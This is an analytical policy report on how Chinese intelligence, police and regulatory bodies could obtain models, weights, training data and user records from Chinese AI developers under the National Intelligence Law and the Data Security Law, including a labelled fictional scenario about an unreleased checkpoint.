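# Chinese state access to models and data at Chinese AI developers

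## What officials could reach inside an AI company, and how

China's leading AI developers are private or stock-market-listed companies in a one-party state. The Chinese Communist Party rules through government ministries and its own offices, and some of those Party offices regulate companies directly. The law requires companies to assist intelligence work. Regulators register many AI services and can test them. Some companies have Party organisations inside them or state funds among their shareholders. Officials may therefore be able to obtain a company's models or data through people, accounts or duties inside the company, without breaking into its computers. Such a route is called an insider channel.

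Foreign governments first worried about these channels because Chinese apps collect so much personal data. A newer concern is that a company that deliberately weakens the AI models it publishes may keep stronger versions internally, which makes it important who can access them. Ding and Anderson reported in November 2026 that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot had scaled down the offensive hacking abilities of their recent models after Beijing proposed a ban on exporting such technology.

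This section mainly concerns eight developers. Alibaba, the e-commerce group, makes the Qwen models. ByteDance, which created TikTok, runs the Doubao chatbot, and Tencent, the owner of WeChat, makes the Hunyuan (or Hy) models. Caixin's *China's Tech Sector Catches AI Funding Fever* (2026) reports that the rest of the field has narrowed to five start-ups: DeepSeek, Zhipu (or Z.ai, maker of GLM), Moonshot (maker of Kimi), MiniMax and StepFun. Zhipu's founders were professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and The Indian Express' *What is GLM-5.2, China's latest open-weight AI model turning heads* describes the firm as strongly backed by the Chinese government.

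### What a developer holds

The most valuable thing officials could reach is usually the model. A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, produces text using billions or trillions of numbers adjusted during training, called model weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and the necessary hardware can run the model. They can also train it further, for instance until it stops refusing dangerous requests.

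A model that is expensive to train can be copied onto a portable drive. DeepSeek (2026) reports that its V4.1-Flash model has 552 billion parameters, or weights, which take up about 550 gigabytes at one byte each. Running a large model is harder than copying it. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars in hardware to operate at full capacity. A copied model is therefore far more useful to an organisation with a data centre than to a lone hacker.

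Developers also train many more models than they release. During training they save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at a given stage, and they build some models only for internal use. According to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*, DeepSeek made its V4 models in 2026 by first training more than ten specialised models for mathematics, code and other tasks, then training a single "student" model to learn from all of them. DeepSeek released the student model to the public.

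Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and by its own figures the released model solves 81% of the problems on a hard test of software exploitation, compared with 90.5% for a model without the restrictions, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The comparison suggests that Moonshot also trained an unrestricted version. If it kept that version, an official looking for a hacking tool would want it rather than the public release.

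Training data is a separate asset. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens (fragments of words), and its technical paper doesn't list the datasets or their licences. A copy of such data could expose personal information the company gathered, and it would show a rival much of how the model was made.

Officials could also reach users' conversations, uploaded files, and account details. Doubao had 155 million weekly users in China and DeepSeek had 81.6 million, according to December 2025 data in The Straits Times' *China's ByteDance releases Doubao 2.0 AI model for 'agent era'*. The police administer rules that require people to register for online services under their real names, as Cory (2026) points out in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, so officials can often trace a conversation held in China to a named person.

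Source code, the least discussed of these assets, includes the programs that train and serve the models and the filters around them. An intelligence service could search the code for flaws and exploit them wherever customers have installed the product.

### Who normally reaches these assets

In an ordinary AI company, the researchers who train models routinely read and write checkpoints. The engineers who run the public service load finished weights onto servers, though few of them need to copy the files elsewhere. A data team manages the training data. Support staff and abuse investigators look at individual conversations, and engineers diagnosing faults may see some too. Most technical staff can usually access the source code, because restricting it slows work down badly.

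Personnel access controls are the rules and systems that determine which staff may reach weights, data or unrestricted models. The basic tool is role-based permission, which limits each account to what the person's job requires, so an advertising salesperson cannot open the checkpoint store. Logs record who opened or copied what, and when. Two-person approval prevents anyone from taking a sensitive step alone. For example, if an engineer tries to copy an unreleased checkpoint to an outside drive, the system holds the request until a colleague approves it, and the log records both names.

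Companies adopt controls such as second approvals and access logs mainly to stop a lone insider, and they can work well for that purpose. An intelligence officer who has recruited one engineer still needs a second employee to approve the copy, and the attempt is logged. The controls do much less when the officer goes to the chief executive, because management can tell both employees to approve the copy or change the permissions for an afternoon. That leaves only the log, which the company owns. The controls also cannot help if the person acting for the state is authorised to open the file and has a good reason to do so.

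What officials could reach therefore depends separately on how tightly a company limits its own staff's access and on whether its management can refuse an official. Chinese developers publish very little about either, and a later section discusses how to interpret that lack of disclosure.

### Published weights and what stays private

Several Chinese developers release their model weights for free. Anyone can download DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash from Hugging Face, a site that hosts models, under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. The security ministry would gain nothing from a secret handover of such a model's weights, because it can download the same files.

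Publishing a model's weights normally releases only a finished version, not the training data, user records, intermediate checkpoints or any unrestricted version of the model. Publication also comes late. Moonshot put Kimi K3.1 Pro on its paid API (an interface through which other companies' software sends requests to the model) on 23 October 2026 and published the weights in November. In the weeks between, only Moonshot and anyone it chose to give access had the files.

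In late 2026, the weights of some of the strongest models were not public. Alibaba launched its flagship Qwen4-Max in November without its weights and promised smaller versions later, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026) recounts that Qwen3-Max, launched in September 2025, was Alibaba's first major model to launch without open weights.

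ByteDance's Doubao line also looks closed, although the evidence is indirect. 鉅亨網's *字節跳動「豆包 2.0」上線！性能對標GPT-5.2、Gemini 3 Pro 但成本更低* lists an app, desktop and web versions, and an API for Doubao 2.0, but no model download. 郑 (2026) reports in *豆包工作接入Kimi K3.1 Pro等多款第三方模型；自变量GreatWall通用具身大模型完成备案* that the company's own models had reached version 2.1 by November.

Tencent and Zhipu launched models and planned to release the weights later. When Tencent released Hy4 on 4 November, it said that the weights and a report on safety testing would follow, but *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (Sunil and Baptista) gives no date for either. Zhipu opened GLM-5.4 to subscribers on 23 November. *智谱发布GLM-5.4，瞄准泛AI编程领域* (罗, 2026) reports that the API would open after a safety assessment and that Zhipu planned to release the weights "responsibly". The same day, *智谱GLM-5.4上线Coding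 Plan* (第一财经, 2026) reported that a three-trillion-parameter Zhipu model might arrive in December. A model that close to launch almost certainly already exists as checkpoints on company servers.

DeepSeek and Moonshot remained the clearest cases of openness. In June, The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closes in on closed-source leaders in coding marathons* compared MiniMax's M3 with other leading open-weight models. Even DeepSeek had yet to launch its larger V4.1-Pro model when it announced V4.1-Flash in September.

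### The officials

The Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's civilian intelligence service, spies abroad and hunts foreign spies at home. The Ministry of Public Security (MPS), the national police, would more often seek a suspect's records from an AI company than a model. The People's Liberation Army has its own intelligence units, which could use a capable model in cyber operations or to sort intercepted material. Cory also points to military-civil fusion, the state policy of adapting commercial technology for military use.

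AI companies deal most with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. It writes and enforces rules on online content, personal data and AI services, as regulators elsewhere do, but it is also a Party body. The CAC grew out of an office in the Party's propaganda system, and Cory, drawing on work by the legal scholar Jamie Horsley, notes that official listings place it under the Party's Central Committee rather than the State Council, China's cabinet. Horsley calls this arrangement a "single institution with two nameplates". The CAC also houses the secretariat of the Party commission on cyberspace, which Xi Jinping chairs.

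Because the CAC is also a Party organ, any material a company gives it is already in the Party's hands. Cory adds that outsiders have no reliable way to tell whether a given CAC decision reflects regulatory policy, Party direction or both. This dual structure removes one possible barrier to sharing company material with the intelligence services, but it does not show that the CAC passes on everything it receives, or any of it.

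Other agencies oversee the economic side of AI. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology licenses telecoms and shapes the rules for industrial data. The State Administration for Market Regulation handles competition and consumer protection. Both joined the CAC and the police in a campaign against abusive algorithms in November 2024, so a company can face four agencies at once. The National Development and Reform Commission, the main planning body, is speeding up new safety standards for AI developers.

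In October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce, which controls exports, proposed rules that could apply directly to models. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, describe a draft that would require companies to get government approval before sharing frontier models abroad, with automatic approval for open-source technology. They think much of the alarm about it is overblown. The draft is not law, but pre-approval would give one more ministry a reason to ask what a model can do.

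Local and central Party committees also supervise the Party organisations inside companies, whose members hold ordinary jobs there.

### Three kinds of access

Access on demand means that an official asks for something and the company must or will provide it. For example, police investigating a fraud might ask a chatbot company for one user's conversations, and an employee would find them and hand them over. The police would not log in to the company's systems, and no one else would need to know about the request. The National Intelligence Law, which requires organisations to cooperate with intelligence work, is the best-known legal basis for such demands.

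Regulatory access covers what a regulator sees because filing, testing or inspection rules require it. Under China's audit rules, for example, Cory reports that a firm handling the personal information of more than ten million people must audit that handling every two years, and that the CAC may require an outside audit of any firm it thinks presents material risks. Doubao and DeepSeek both have far more than ten million users. An audit shows how a company stores and uses its records, but it does not by itself give the regulator the records, let alone the model weights. Similarly, a regulator who tests a model by asking it questions learns how it answers but does not get a copy.

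The least visible kind of access is standing presence, meaning people inside the company who also answer to the Party or to a state shareholder. For example, a vice-president who is also secretary of the company's Party committee could learn in management meetings that a stronger unreleased model exists, without anyone making a request or a regulator opening a file. Whether the vice-president could also copy the model's weights depends on their account permissions. Standing presence may matter most as a supplement to formal demands, because officials have to know that something exists before they can ask for it.

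### Could, has and routinely does

Writing on this subject often merges three claims that need separate evidence: that the Chinese state could obtain access, that it has done so, and that it does so routinely. The text of the laws and the absence of courts able to block a demand largely establish the first claim. The second requires a documented case, such as a court filing, a leaked order or a former employee's account that holds up when checked. The third requires many such cases or a document describing a standing practice.

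Cory argues that Chinese officials always have a legal way to compel access. He concedes that public evidence cannot settle whether China deliberately gathers data through its companies' overseas expansion, but says this matters less than it might appear because the law makes the data accessible either way. That is a fair conclusion for a foreign ministry deciding whether its diplomats may use a Chinese chatbot, since the possibility of access is reason enough to refuse. It helps much less in judging whether the MSS holds an unrestricted version of Kimi today, because the laws would have much the same wording whether or not it does.

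Officials may also not use a power they have. Webster thinks Beijing certainly has the ability to stop companies from releasing weights, and he infers from the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials did not see those releases as an unacceptable risk. He can infer this because releases are public, whereas a handover of chat records or checkpoints leaves no such public sign. Cory stresses that no Chinese rule requires anyone to disclose when the state gains access, so a year without reported cases could mean that officials never asked or that they asked often and everyone kept quiet.

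## The National Intelligence Law

The National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) is the law usually cited for state access on demand. The legislature's Standing Committee adopted it on 27 June 2017, and it took effect the next day. The committee amended the law in April 2018. China Justice Observer's *National Intelligence Law of China* (2018) lists the amended version as valid. It still has 32 articles, and those setting out companies' main duties kept their numbers.

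Several analysts doubt that the law changed much in practice. *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*, published by the Canadian intelligence service, describes the law as codifying what China's intelligence agencies already did, while adding some new principles. Carlsson (2025) argues in *Kinas underrättelselag*, a briefing for Sweden's national centre on China, that citizens had to help the intelligence services long before 2017. She attributes this obligation to custom and to the balance of power between the Party-state and everyone else, and argues that the statute confirmed it. The debate therefore concerns both the law's wording and how much legal wording matters in China.

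### What the articles provide

Article 5 names three groups of agencies that can use the law against a company: the state security organs (the MSS and its local bureaus), police intelligence units, and military intelligence. The CAC is not among them, but Article 5 also requires all other relevant state organs to work closely with the intelligence agencies, so a regulator that holds material from an AI company has its own duty to cooperate.

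Article 7, the law's best-known provision, obliges every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work "in accordance with law", and to keep secret whatever they learn about that work. Article 14 allows intelligence agencies, when lawfully carrying out that work, to require organisations and citizens to provide necessary support, assistance and cooperation. Neither article lists the forms this help may take, so either could plausibly cover files, an engineer's time or computing time.

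The law also allows voluntary cooperation. Under Article 12, intelligence agencies may form cooperative relationships with individuals and organisations and entrust work to them, and Article 9 provides rewards for major contributions. An AI laboratory could choose to adapt a model for an intelligence agency as a contractor.

How far these duties extend depends on what counts as intelligence work, which the law never defines. Article 11 comes closest to a definition. It directs the agencies to collect and handle information about conduct that endangers China's security or interests, in order to prevent, stop or punish it. The conduct must be carried out, directed or funded by foreign organisations or individuals, or involve people in China colluding with them. Article 2 is far broader. It describes intelligence work as informing major national decisions and protecting sovereignty, people's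 welfare, economic and social development and other important interests.

Article 10 lets the agencies use the necessary methods, means and channels "at home and abroad". The best-known American reading of the law, the FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2020), credits this to Article 11, but the wording is in Article 10. (The FCC is the US telecoms regulator, and this order barred the use of a federal subsidy fund for equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company.)

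Under Articles 16 and 17, intelligence staff with the right credentials may, in line with state regulations, enter restricted places, question organisations and individuals, and consult or take away relevant files, materials and articles. They may also get priority use of vehicles, communications equipment, sites and buildings, or requisition them, and may set up their own workplaces and equipment there. They must return or restore what they used, pay for it, and compensate for losses. These terms suit physical property better than model weights, because an agency that copies weights leaves the owner with the original and has nothing obvious to return.

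*Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (Tanner 2017) points out that the Counterespionage Law of 2014 and the Cybersecurity Law already contained similar powers of entry and inspection. It also warns that officials might keep the law's detailed implementing rules secret or circulate them only internally. If they did, a company could not check whether an officer had followed the "relevant state regulations" that Articles 12, 16 and 17 invoke.

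The law limits the agencies' powers. Article 8 requires them to act lawfully, respect human rights and protect the legitimate rights of individuals and organisations. Article 19 forbids staff to exceed their powers or disclose trade secrets and personal information, and Article 31 provides penalties for staff who do. Under Article 25, the state compensates people and organisations that lose property by helping the agencies. Article 27 gives anyone the right to report abuses, requires the authority that receives a complaint to investigate it promptly, and bans retaliation.

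Article 14, which lets the agencies demand help, lacks the "strict approval procedures" that Article 15 requires before they use technical reconnaissance, meaning covert technical surveillance. DigiChina's *Five Important Takeaways From China's Draft Data Security Law* describes an approval clause in that draft, the forerunner of Article 35 of the final law, as a possible step towards limiting Article 14.

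Under Article 28, anyone who obstructs lawful intelligence work may face discipline from their employer on an intelligence agency's recommendation, or a warning or up to 15 days' detention from the state security organs or the police. If the obstruction amounts to a crime, they are prosecuted. Article 29 sets the same penalties for leaking state secrets connected with intelligence work. Neither article provides for fining companies.

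### The missing word "enterprises"

The draft of 16 May 2017 explicitly named companies. Carlsson quotes its Article 6, which placed the duty on state organs, armed forces, political parties, social organisations, enterprises and citizens, among others. The final Article 7 mentions only organisations and citizens.

Tanner reads the change as a retreat by drafters who tried to place explicit demands on companies and then had to soften them. He doubts that foreign businesses gained much relief, because officials could still approach a company's staff as individuals or citizens. Carlsson, by contrast, thinks that because the law does not define "organisations", the drafters deliberately chose the general word to cover every type.

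Carlsson's reading fits the final text better. A company is an organisation in the ordinary sense of the word, and none of the 32 articles exempts companies. The deletion may still reflect an objection to the explicit wording during the few weeks of public discussion. Neither writer cites a case in which the change helped a company refuse a request.

### Defence or offence

Tanner mainly argues that the law moved citizens' duties from defence to offence. The Counterespionage Law required people and organisations to prevent and stop espionage against China, while the National Intelligence Law requires them to help China's own agencies gather intelligence. He cites Articles 7 and 14 and the breadth of Article 2, which ties intelligence work to Xi Jinping's "overall" concept of national security. That concept covers military, political, economic, social and technological matters, so almost any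 subject could fall under it.

Gu Bin, of Beijing Foreign Studies University, disagreed in the *Financial Times*, arguing that intelligence work under the law must be defensive and that Article 7 does not authorise pre-emptive spying. Jeremy Daum, founder of the legal translation site China Law Translate, later gave this reading firmer support from the law's text in *What China's National Intelligence Law Says, And Why it Doesn't Matter* (2024). Daum finds it far from clear that Article 7 was meant to make people actively help gather or share information. He treats Article 11, which concerns foreign-linked threats to China, as the best guide to what "intelligence work" means.

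On this reading, a duty to help with intelligence work is mostly a duty to help catch spies. That fits Article 11 reasonably well, but it is harder to square with Article 2, under which intelligence also informs national decision-making, and with Article 10, which has the agencies work abroad. Article 11 also describes what the agencies must collect without limiting them to it. A Chinese official could defend either the broad or the narrow reading from the text, and in practice the agencies would choose between them.

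The distinction between defensive and offensive intelligence work matters less for an AI company than it did for Huawei. Critics feared that Huawei would have to spy on its customers abroad, which is offensive work. An agency that requested a model's weights could use the same model to help defend Chinese networks or break into foreign ones.

### Huawei's lawyers and their critics

The most detailed defence of the narrow reading came from lawyers hired by Huawei, which wanted to head off the FCC's subsidy rule. In May 2018 two lawyers from Zhong Lun, a well-known Beijing firm, submitted a declaration to the FCC arguing that the Chinese authorities could not compel Huawei to install backdoors (hidden ways into equipment), eavesdropping facilities or other spyware in what it made or sold. They also argued that Huawei's subsidiaries and employees outside China were outside the law's territorial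 jurisdiction.

Huawei then circulated the opinion in Europe with a review by the well-known British law firm Clifford Chance, and its publicity presented the two documents as independent legal advice. Sinopsis, a Czech research project on China, describes the review, which was marked confidential, in *Lawfare by proxy*. The review states that the material should not be taken as a legal opinion on how Chinese law applies, so it adds very little legal support to the opinion.

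Sinopsis also reported that one of the opinion's two authors, Chen Jihong, was a Communist Party member whom official bodies had honoured as an outstanding Party lawyer, and that the firm's founding partner was its deputy Party secretary. Party membership does not make a lawyer's argument wrong, but a stronger reason for doubt is that, according to Sinopsis, Chinese lawyers who openly challenge the Party risk disbarment, imprisonment and torture. A Beijing firm would therefore be unlikely to publish the opposite conclusion even if it believed it, so the opinion's favourable verdict is weak evidence about the law.

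Donald Clarke, a law professor at George Washington University, responded to the declaration's arguments in a March 2019 paper. The blog post *Huawei* (2019), which quotes his announcement of the paper, summarises two main objections. The first is that the declaration covered demands from the central government but not those that provincial and local governments might make. The second, more fundamental objection is that law does not constrain the Chinese government in such matters. Clarke says officials can pressure a company or individual in many ways besides prosecution. He acknowledged that another American specialist, Jacques deLisle of the University of Pennsylvania, had submitted a statement that largely supported Huawei.

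Lester Ross, a partner at the American firm WilmerHale who practises in Beijing, told the Financial Times that it was "disingenuous" to rely on the law's failure to mention backdoors, because the larger issue was how Huawei must cooperate with intelligence work. Zhong Lun replied that the law does not compel "malicious activities", which would breach the constitution's protection of privacy. Other lawyers told the newspaper that Huawei would find it especially hard to refuse a request for data stored in China, and Wang Congwei, of the Beijing Jingshi firm, said it could not refuse.

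Even if Zhong Lun was right about backdoors, its opinion does not settle whether an AI laboratory may refuse to hand over weights or chat records stored on a server in China. Building a backdoor into a foreign customer's network means altering a product, possibly committing a crime abroad, and leaving something that an engineer may later find, while copying a stored file involves none of this. The privacy argument might offer some protection to users' conversations, but it does not apply to a checkpoint, which is company property.

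The FCC rejected Huawei's case in June 2020, citing the law's broad wording and doubts about Chinese institutions. It found the law vague, and said it would have expected precise wording if the drafters had meant to impose a narrow duty. It also noted that Huawei's own interpretation could not bind the Chinese government, and that Huawei's expert on Chinese law had conceded that his opinion was purely legal and took no account of political realities. That concession probably hurt Huawei's position more than any point about the text.

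In the order, the regulator was deciding whether to spend American subsidies on Huawei equipment, so it only had to find that the law could reasonably permit compulsion. Its findings support the claim that Beijing could obtain help from a Chinese technology company, but they do not document a case in which Beijing used this law to do so.

### What a refusal would cost

Daum also points out that Article 7 contains no penalty of its own. Article 28 punishes people who obstruct intelligence work, which is different from failing to support it. Daum adds that Article 7 requires cooperation only "in accordance with law", and he thinks this could allow other statutes, such as the Personal Information Protection Law, to limit what an agency may demand.

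Tanner observed in 2017 that the law does not define obstruction or distinguish it from a failure to cooperate. That distinction would protect companies if independent courts enforced it. The state security organs can make the request, treat a refusal as obstruction, and then issue the warning or order the detention themselves. In the United States, Tanner noted, companies have sued over intelligence demands and the secrecy clauses attached to them. He found nothing in the Chinese law about suspending an improper demand while someone reviews it, and he suspected that companies could complain only to the agencies themselves.

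Huawei told the FCC that it could seek relief in court. The FCC had little confidence in this, and cited Zhou Qiang, then China's chief justice, who told the courts to resist Western ideas such as judicial independence. It also relied on a US government submission stating that the Party appoints, promotes and dismisses judges and that local governments control the courts' budgets. A Chinese court might still rule against a local police station in a minor case, but it seems much less likely to stop the MSS from obtaining a model.

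The statutory penalties are modest and fall on individuals. Fifteen days' detention is little threat to a company worth billions of dollars, although it might well frighten the person who would serve it. The company faces greater risks outside this law. An AI developer needs officials' goodwill to register its services, win public contracts and raise money from state funds, so an official who wanted a favour would not have to mention Article 28. The FCC noted that Google closed its Chinese search engine under pressure to censor results, an option that a company headquartered in China probably does not have.

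The missing penalty therefore matters little when an MSS officer makes a direct request. Daum accepts this and writes that companies would find it hard to meaningfully resist such requests. He also states in his title that the law's wording doesn't matter. He and Clarke disagree less than their positions in the debate suggest, because both think the state's power over companies comes from outside Article 7.

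The law's text does not require a laboratory to tell the MSS, unprompted, that it has trained a powerful model, and keeping quiet about one is not an offence under Article 28. This counts against another common claim, that the law makes every Chinese company a standing arm of the intelligence services.

Foreign governments often cite the law because, as Sinopsis observes, it is easier in a public warning to point to a published statute than to explain the Chinese political system or reveal classified incidents. Readers of these warnings may conclude that the statute creates the risk. But Clarke's argument would still hold if Beijing repealed the law, and so would most of Daum's.

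### Subsidiaries and staff abroad

Chinese AI companies run offices, cloud services and apps outside China, so it matters whether the law applies to those operations. Zhong Lun said it does not, but the FCC disagreed. The FCC relied partly on an analysis by the Swedish law firm Mannheimer Swartling, which found that the National Intelligence Law lacks the territorial limits contained in China's National Security Law and Cybersecurity Law. Because the law also does not define "organisation", the FCC concluded that the duty could extend to a whole corporate group, including a subsidiary in the United States. Mannheimer Swartling read an English version literally, without applying Chinese methods of interpretation, so its analysis shows what the text permits, not how a Chinese authority would apply it.

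Carlsson thinks the law covers a foreign company's branch in China but not the parent company abroad. A group with a Chinese parent is different, because a company's nationality usually follows its headquarters, and she finds nothing in the law that prevents it from covering the entire group.

The jurisdictional question may not matter, however. Carlsson notes that a Chinese parent can instruct its subsidiaries to cooperate and can put Chinese citizens in management posts abroad to make this easier. If engineers in Beijing can open a database in Singapore, an officer in Beijing can get the records through them. Protecting records abroad takes either a technical barrier that the parent cannot lift or a foreign law that makes the subsidiary's managers personally afraid to comply.

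Individuals are more exposed than subsidiaries. Carlsson argues that Chinese citizens owe the duty wherever they live, and that the authorities can also press non-citizens through relatives or property in China. That pressure does not depend on legal jurisdiction over the person. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center, or NCSC (2023), warned that Chinese laws may also compel Chinese nationals who work for American firms in China to assist intelligence efforts. A foreign developer with a team in Shanghai therefore faces a version of this risk too.

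### The government's denials

The Chinese government rejects the broad reading. According to Sinopsis, Huawei's publicity in Poland included a statement by a Foreign Ministry spokesperson that Chinese institutions do not require backdoors. The ministry's best-known statement on data held abroad came in March 2023, while the US Congress was questioning TikTok's chief executive. Spokesperson Mao Ning said that China had never asked companies or individuals to break local law by collecting or providing such data, and never would.

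If Beijing keeps the promise, it is useful to foreign customers whose records stay outside China, but it has three gaps when applied to AI developers. It does not apply to data stored in China, where several of these companies keep most of their data. It concerns data, so a request for model weights would not obviously break it. It also covers only requests that would breach the foreign country's law, so it allows any request that country has not prohibited.

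A spokesperson's statement is also not legally binding, since no court would enforce it against the MSS. But a documented case of the kind Mao denied would embarrass the ministry diplomatically, which gives officials a reason to avoid such requests or hide them well. Article 7 makes hiding them easier, because any company that knew of a request would have to keep it secret.

### An invented case: the unreleased checkpoint

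In this fictional case, a Chinese laboratory has trained a model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The laboratory plans to publish a version with much of that ability removed and keeps the full checkpoint on its own servers. An officer from the city's state security bureau, a local arm of the MSS, visits the laboratory's general counsel and asks for a copy of the checkpoint.

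The officer may use Article 14 because they belong to one of the three groups in Article 5. An officer from police or military intelligence could make the same request. Neither a CAC official nor the secretary of the company's Party committee could use Article 14, though either might pass on a message or mention beforehand that the checkpoint existed.

The counsel knows Daum's argument and asks what intelligence work the model is for. Article 11 does not fit the request well, because the weights contain no information about foreign plots. The officer replies that the bureau will use the model to trace foreign hackers. That answer satisfies Article 11 and makes the checkpoint "necessary support" under Article 14. The counsel cannot verify the officer's answer, and the laboratory cannot stop the bureau from using its copy against foreign networks a month later.

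If a laboratory's counsel hesitates, an intelligence officer can show credentials and ask under Article 16 to take away "files, materials and articles". That phrase can easily be read to cover a file of model weights, although the drafters probably had paper and equipment in mind in 2017. Article 17 also lets the officer requisition space in the laboratory's data centre and run the model there.

The counsel has a little room to bargain. The laboratory could offer to run the bureau's prompts on its own servers instead of handing over the weights. The bureau would have good reason to refuse, because the laboratory would then have a record of what the bureau asked. The counsel could also ask for a written request, or for payment, since Article 25 promises compensation for losses. It is unknown whether officers accept such terms.

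If the counsel refuses altogether, the bureau may treat this as obstruction, and the counsel risks a warning or up to 15 days' detention, and possibly a criminal case. Zhong Lun's *Navigating China's National Security Compliance* explains that state security organs are both administrative enforcers and criminal investigators, so the body that requested the checkpoint could also open the investigation. Tanner notes that Chinese criminal procedure gives people under questioning no right to silence, and that it is unclear whether intelligence inquiries now carry the same duty to answer. The counsel could complain under Article 27, but nothing in the law would suspend the request in the meantime.

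More likely, the counsel calls the chief executive, who considers what else the company needs from the authorities and agrees to the request. An engineer starts the copy and a second employee approves it, as the company's personnel access controls require. The log may record the copy as a routine backup.

At this point, only the counsel, the chief executive and the two employees know within the company. Article 7 requires them to keep the secret, and under Article 29 they could be detained or prosecuted for leaking it. The foreign investors, the outside auditors and most of the research staff are not told. Customers notice no change because the original file is still in place and the service runs as before.

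The officer could also bypass management. A 2012 report by the US House Intelligence Committee, which the FCC cites, warned that Chinese intelligence services need only recruit working-level technicians or managers. Article 12 allows the bureau to form a cooperative relationship with a single engineer, and the secrecy duty would then bar the engineer from telling their employer. Access controls would be a real obstacle to this approach, because a security team that found an unexplained copy in the logs would treat it as theft. The company's leaders might first learn of the request when an officer asked them to drop the investigation.

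## The Data Security Law and police inspections

The National Intelligence Law obliges companies to help without specifying what they must hand over. The National People's Congress' later *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) deals specifically with data, and both ordinary police officers and the MSS can use it. The legislature's Standing Committee adopted it on 10 June 2021, and it took effect that September. Article 3 defines data as any record of information, in electronic or any other form, which includes chat logs, training sets, source code and model weights.

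### Requests from the police and the MSS

Article 35 requires the organisations and individuals concerned to cooperate when the police or a state security organ needs data to protect national security or investigate a crime. The agency must first complete "strict approval formalities" under state rules, according to the official English text from the National People's Congress.

The Data Security Law gives officers a firmer basis for demanding a checkpoint than the older law's "files, materials and articles", because its definition of data leaves little room to argue that weights fall outside it. A company's lawyer can instead ask whether the officer has completed the required approval.

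Article 35 covers only the police and state security, so neither military intelligence nor the CAC can use it. Article 54 leaves military data security to separate rules from the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces.

The approval requirement probably does not restrain the MSS much. The final text does not give Article 35 priority over Article 14 of the National Intelligence Law, so an officer without an approval could still make the demand under Article 14.

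Article 35 also does not address where data is stored. Cory reads the law as requiring Chinese companies to turn over data generated abroad on request, which can put them in conflict with privacy laws in the countries where they operate. The text only partly supports this reading, because Article 2 applies the law to data processing inside China, and to processing abroad only when it harms China's security, its public interest or the rights of its citizens and organisations. However, "processing" includes using, transmitting and providing data, so an engineer in Beijing who opens a foreign database is arguably processing data in China.

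### Who approves a request

The law does not identify the office that approves an Article 35 request. DigiChina's *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), a second English translation, from a Stanford University project, makes it clearer than the official version that the requesting agencies themselves must go through the procedure, but both refer only to "relevant State provisions". The approver could be a county police chief, a department of the ministry in Beijing or someone outside the agency, and a company's protection would depend greatly on which it is.

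No article requires the agencies to publish or count approvals, or to show one to the company that receives the request. The articles also don't require anyone to tell the person whose records the police have taken.

The law also has no provision for appeals against a request. Article 12 lets anyone complain to the "competent departments" about a breach of the law, and Article 50 provides for sanctions against officials who abuse their powers as data regulators. But Article 6 includes the police and state security organs among the bodies that supervise data security, so the MSS might handle a complaint about its own request.

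Article 24 sets up national security reviews of data processing and expressly makes their decisions final. Clifford Chance's *PRC Data Security Law* (2021) told clients that they could seek no remedy in China against such a decision. Article 35 has no similar provision, so a company could argue that the drafters did not mean to rule out challenges to demands for data under that article. Whether a Chinese court would accept a case on that basis is unknown.

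### Foreign courts and the fines

Article 36 bars organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement bodies without approval from the competent Chinese authorities. Cory notes that the ban covers all data, however harmless, and cites the law firm Jones Day's finding that the law does not explain what counts as a transfer or how to obtain approval. Clifford Chance asked whether foreign tax, competition and financial regulators count as enforcement bodies, and whether the ban applies to data that has already left China.

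The ban also makes it harder for outsiders to learn how officials use Article 35. Suppose a European privacy regulator suspects that a Chinese chatbot company gave users' conversations to the police. The best evidence would be the company's access logs. If the logs are in China and the regulator counts as an enforcement body, the company needs Beijing's approval to release them.

Article 48 sets the penalties for breaking either rule.

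| Breach | Fine on the company (yuan) | Fine on responsible staff (yuan) | Suspension of business or loss of licence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusing an Article 35 request | 50,000 to 500,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 | Not in Article 48 |
| Giving data to a foreign court or police force without approval | 100,000 to 1 million | 10,000 to 100,000 | Not at this level |
| The same, with serious consequences | 1 million to 5 million | 50,000 to 500,000 | Possible |

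A company that refuses a police request for data risks a fine of up to 500,000 yuan (about $74,000 at 6.8 yuan to the dollar). The maximum fine for giving data to a foreign court without permission from the Chinese authorities is ten times as much, and the company may also lose its licence. The fine for refusing the police is mandatory, but the authorities may choose not to impose the lower fine for disclosure abroad, which is 100,000 to 1 million yuan. Fines for individual staff who refuse a police request are optional in the official translation of the law and mandatory in DigiChina's.

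The gap probably exists because foreign courts can impose heavy penalties, so a Chinese fine has to be large enough to compete with them. Companies are not fined abroad for cooperating with their local police. The authorities may also have expected few refusals at home, where they have stronger means of persuasion than a fine.

The law punishes some administrative failings more heavily than defying the police. Under Article 45, a company that neglects its data security duties and then refuses to correct the problem faces a fine of up to 2 million yuan and may lose its licence. A 500,000 yuan fine for defying the police would have little effect on a company the size of ByteDance. If developers comply with Article 35 requests, they probably do so more because they need official goodwill than because of the fine. Under Article 52, a breach can also lead to police penalties or prosecution if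 it is an offence under another law.

### Important data, core data and training sets

The law also ranks data by its importance and by the harm that a leak or misuse could cause. Under Article 21, a national coordinating body oversees a catalogue of important data, and regions, ministries and industries draw up their own detailed catalogues. Core data, which is subject to stricter rules, is data that concerns national security, the "lifelines" of the economy, important aspects of people's lives or major public interests. A company that breaks the core data rules and endangers China's security or development interests faces a fine of 2 million to 10 million yuan.

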